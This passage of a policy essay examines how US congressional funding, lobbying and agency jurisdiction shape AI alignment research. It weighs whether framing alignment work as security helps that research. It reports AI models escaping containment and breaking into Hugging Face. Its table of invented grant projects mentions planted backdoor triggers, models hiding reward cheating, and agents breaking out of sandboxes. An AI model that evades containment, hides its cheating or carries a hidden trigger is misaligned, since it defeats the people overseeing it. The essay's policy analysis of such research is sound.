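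Lobbyists on both sides have concentrated on other things. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that technology companies responded to the escapes by pitching ideas that would keep their federal contracts flowing. Safety groups have put much of their public effort into rules. In June, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The group also posted the April letter asking for more money for NIST, but a letter with 26 signatures puts much less pressure on a member than advertisements in their home state. Focusing on rules may be sensible, since one binding rule could make companies spend more on safety than Congress would ever appropriate.

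Stopgap funding has the clearest mechanism, because its ban on new starts blocks new programs on any subject. This explains the delays well, but not why alignment research in particular is scarce. Congress is slow even with subjects it likes. Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity specialist, told a House Homeland Security subcommittee in April that important cybersecurity legislation had been blocked partly by the administration, and also by "unrelated partisan fights" and disagreements between the chambers (Montgomery, 2026). For example, Obernolte and Trahan's draft would have renewed the law on sharing threat information through 2035, but political objections to CISA had helped hold up a long renewal.

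The last alternative is that someone can think loss of control is a serious and near danger and still believe, on principle, that the companies building the systems should pay to prevent it. This view was prominent at a House Oversight hearing on December 2, covered in CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said companies that build models capable of such hacks must secure the systems they run them on. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which generally favors light regulation, argued that the incidents "trace back to human decisions", since people designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials and set the objectives. He wanted existing law to hold those people to a standard of reasonable care.

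The argument for leaving this research to AI companies is strong. They have the models, the computers and the profits, and a public grant could end up paying for work they would have done anyway. But a company can keep its results to itself, and regulators who depend on those results can't easily check them. A company also has little reason to study problems that only its competitors' models have. As a compromise, Congress could charge developers fees to pay for independent research. It already charges drug companies fees that cover part of the cost of reviewing their products.

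A small budget for alignment research doesn't by itself show that Congress dismisses the risk, so it can't settle whether the sorting steers the money. Members would fund little if they thought loss of control was far-fetched, but also if they took it seriously and expected companies such as OpenAI to pay for the research.

White House priorities and stopgap funding together seem to explain the amount of money better than the sorting does. The sorting and jurisdiction have more to do with which projects applicants can describe in terms an agency will accept.

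### Calling it security

That gives alignment researchers a reason to describe their work as security. *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, found that the public image of an issue and the institutions that handle it tend to change together. When people came to see nuclear power as dangerous rather than as a source of cheap energy, new committees, regulators and courts took it up, and policy changed. A researcher who calls a misaligned agent a security threat is trying to make the same kind of change on a small scale.

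The size of the defense budget makes it tempting to label an AI risk a security risk. Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027* describes a bill of nearly $1.1 trillion that includes $812 million for two additional missile defense radars. The radar funding alone is about 30 times what the administration wants for CAISI. Risks labeled as security also fit existing agencies, since the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and CISA all have staff whose job is to deal with hostile behavior in computer systems.

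The security label can also cover work on risks with no human attacker, by treating the model itself as the possible intruder. Apollo Research presented its tests for scheming as "AI security" when it wrote about the 2026 defense law, and Cantwell and Rounds did much the same with sandbox evasion. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) called the Hugging Face break-in a "cybersecurity incident" two days after OpenAI disclosed it.

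But a program manager who has money for security will still prefer some projects to others. The four below are invented.

| Project | Under a security label | Under an alignment label |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a hidden trigger in a coding model, then build a tool that finds it | Likely, since a spy could plant one | Doubtful. NSF's 2023 program excluded work on adversaries |
| Train 20 copies of a model with different rewards and see which ones learn to hide their cheating | Unlikely, since nobody is attacking | Likely |
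| Measure how often agents break out of a sandbox, and how | Likely | Likely |
| Encrypt a model's weights so that a thief can't use them | Likely | No |

The trigger project is the best case for the security label. If a university team wanted $1 million for it, a defense agency could justify the grant in one sentence about Chinese sabotage, and the finished tool might also catch some bad behavior that nobody planted.

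The reward project is the best counterexample. It could show developers which changes in training stop a model from hiding its cheating. A reviewer in a security program would reasonably ask who the adversary is. The team could say it is the model, but the reviewer might then prefer to fund a stronger sandbox, which works against any intruder and is ready sooner. If all public money went through security programs, the government would get better at containing misaligned models but learn little about how to avoid making them.

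Security programs have other drawbacks. Some of the work would be secret, so outside researchers couldn't check or build on it. Citizenship rules can exclude good applicants. A member of Congress who sees a large sum for "AI security" might assume it covers loss of control and turn down a request for alignment research as a duplicate. CISA's troubles also suggest that placing a program in a security agency doesn't necessarily protect it.

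Britain's experience suggests that the narrowing is avoidable. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to emphasize crime and national security, and that July the institute launched the Alignment Project. The institute's name mattered less than what its staff wanted to fund and what their instructions allowed.

American appropriators could get much of the same effect with broad wording. If they told CAISI to study "hidden or unintended behavior in AI models, whether or not an adversary caused it", a member worried about Beijing could vote for the line, and both the trigger project and the reward project would qualify. Members wouldn't have to agree on whether the reward project was speculative.
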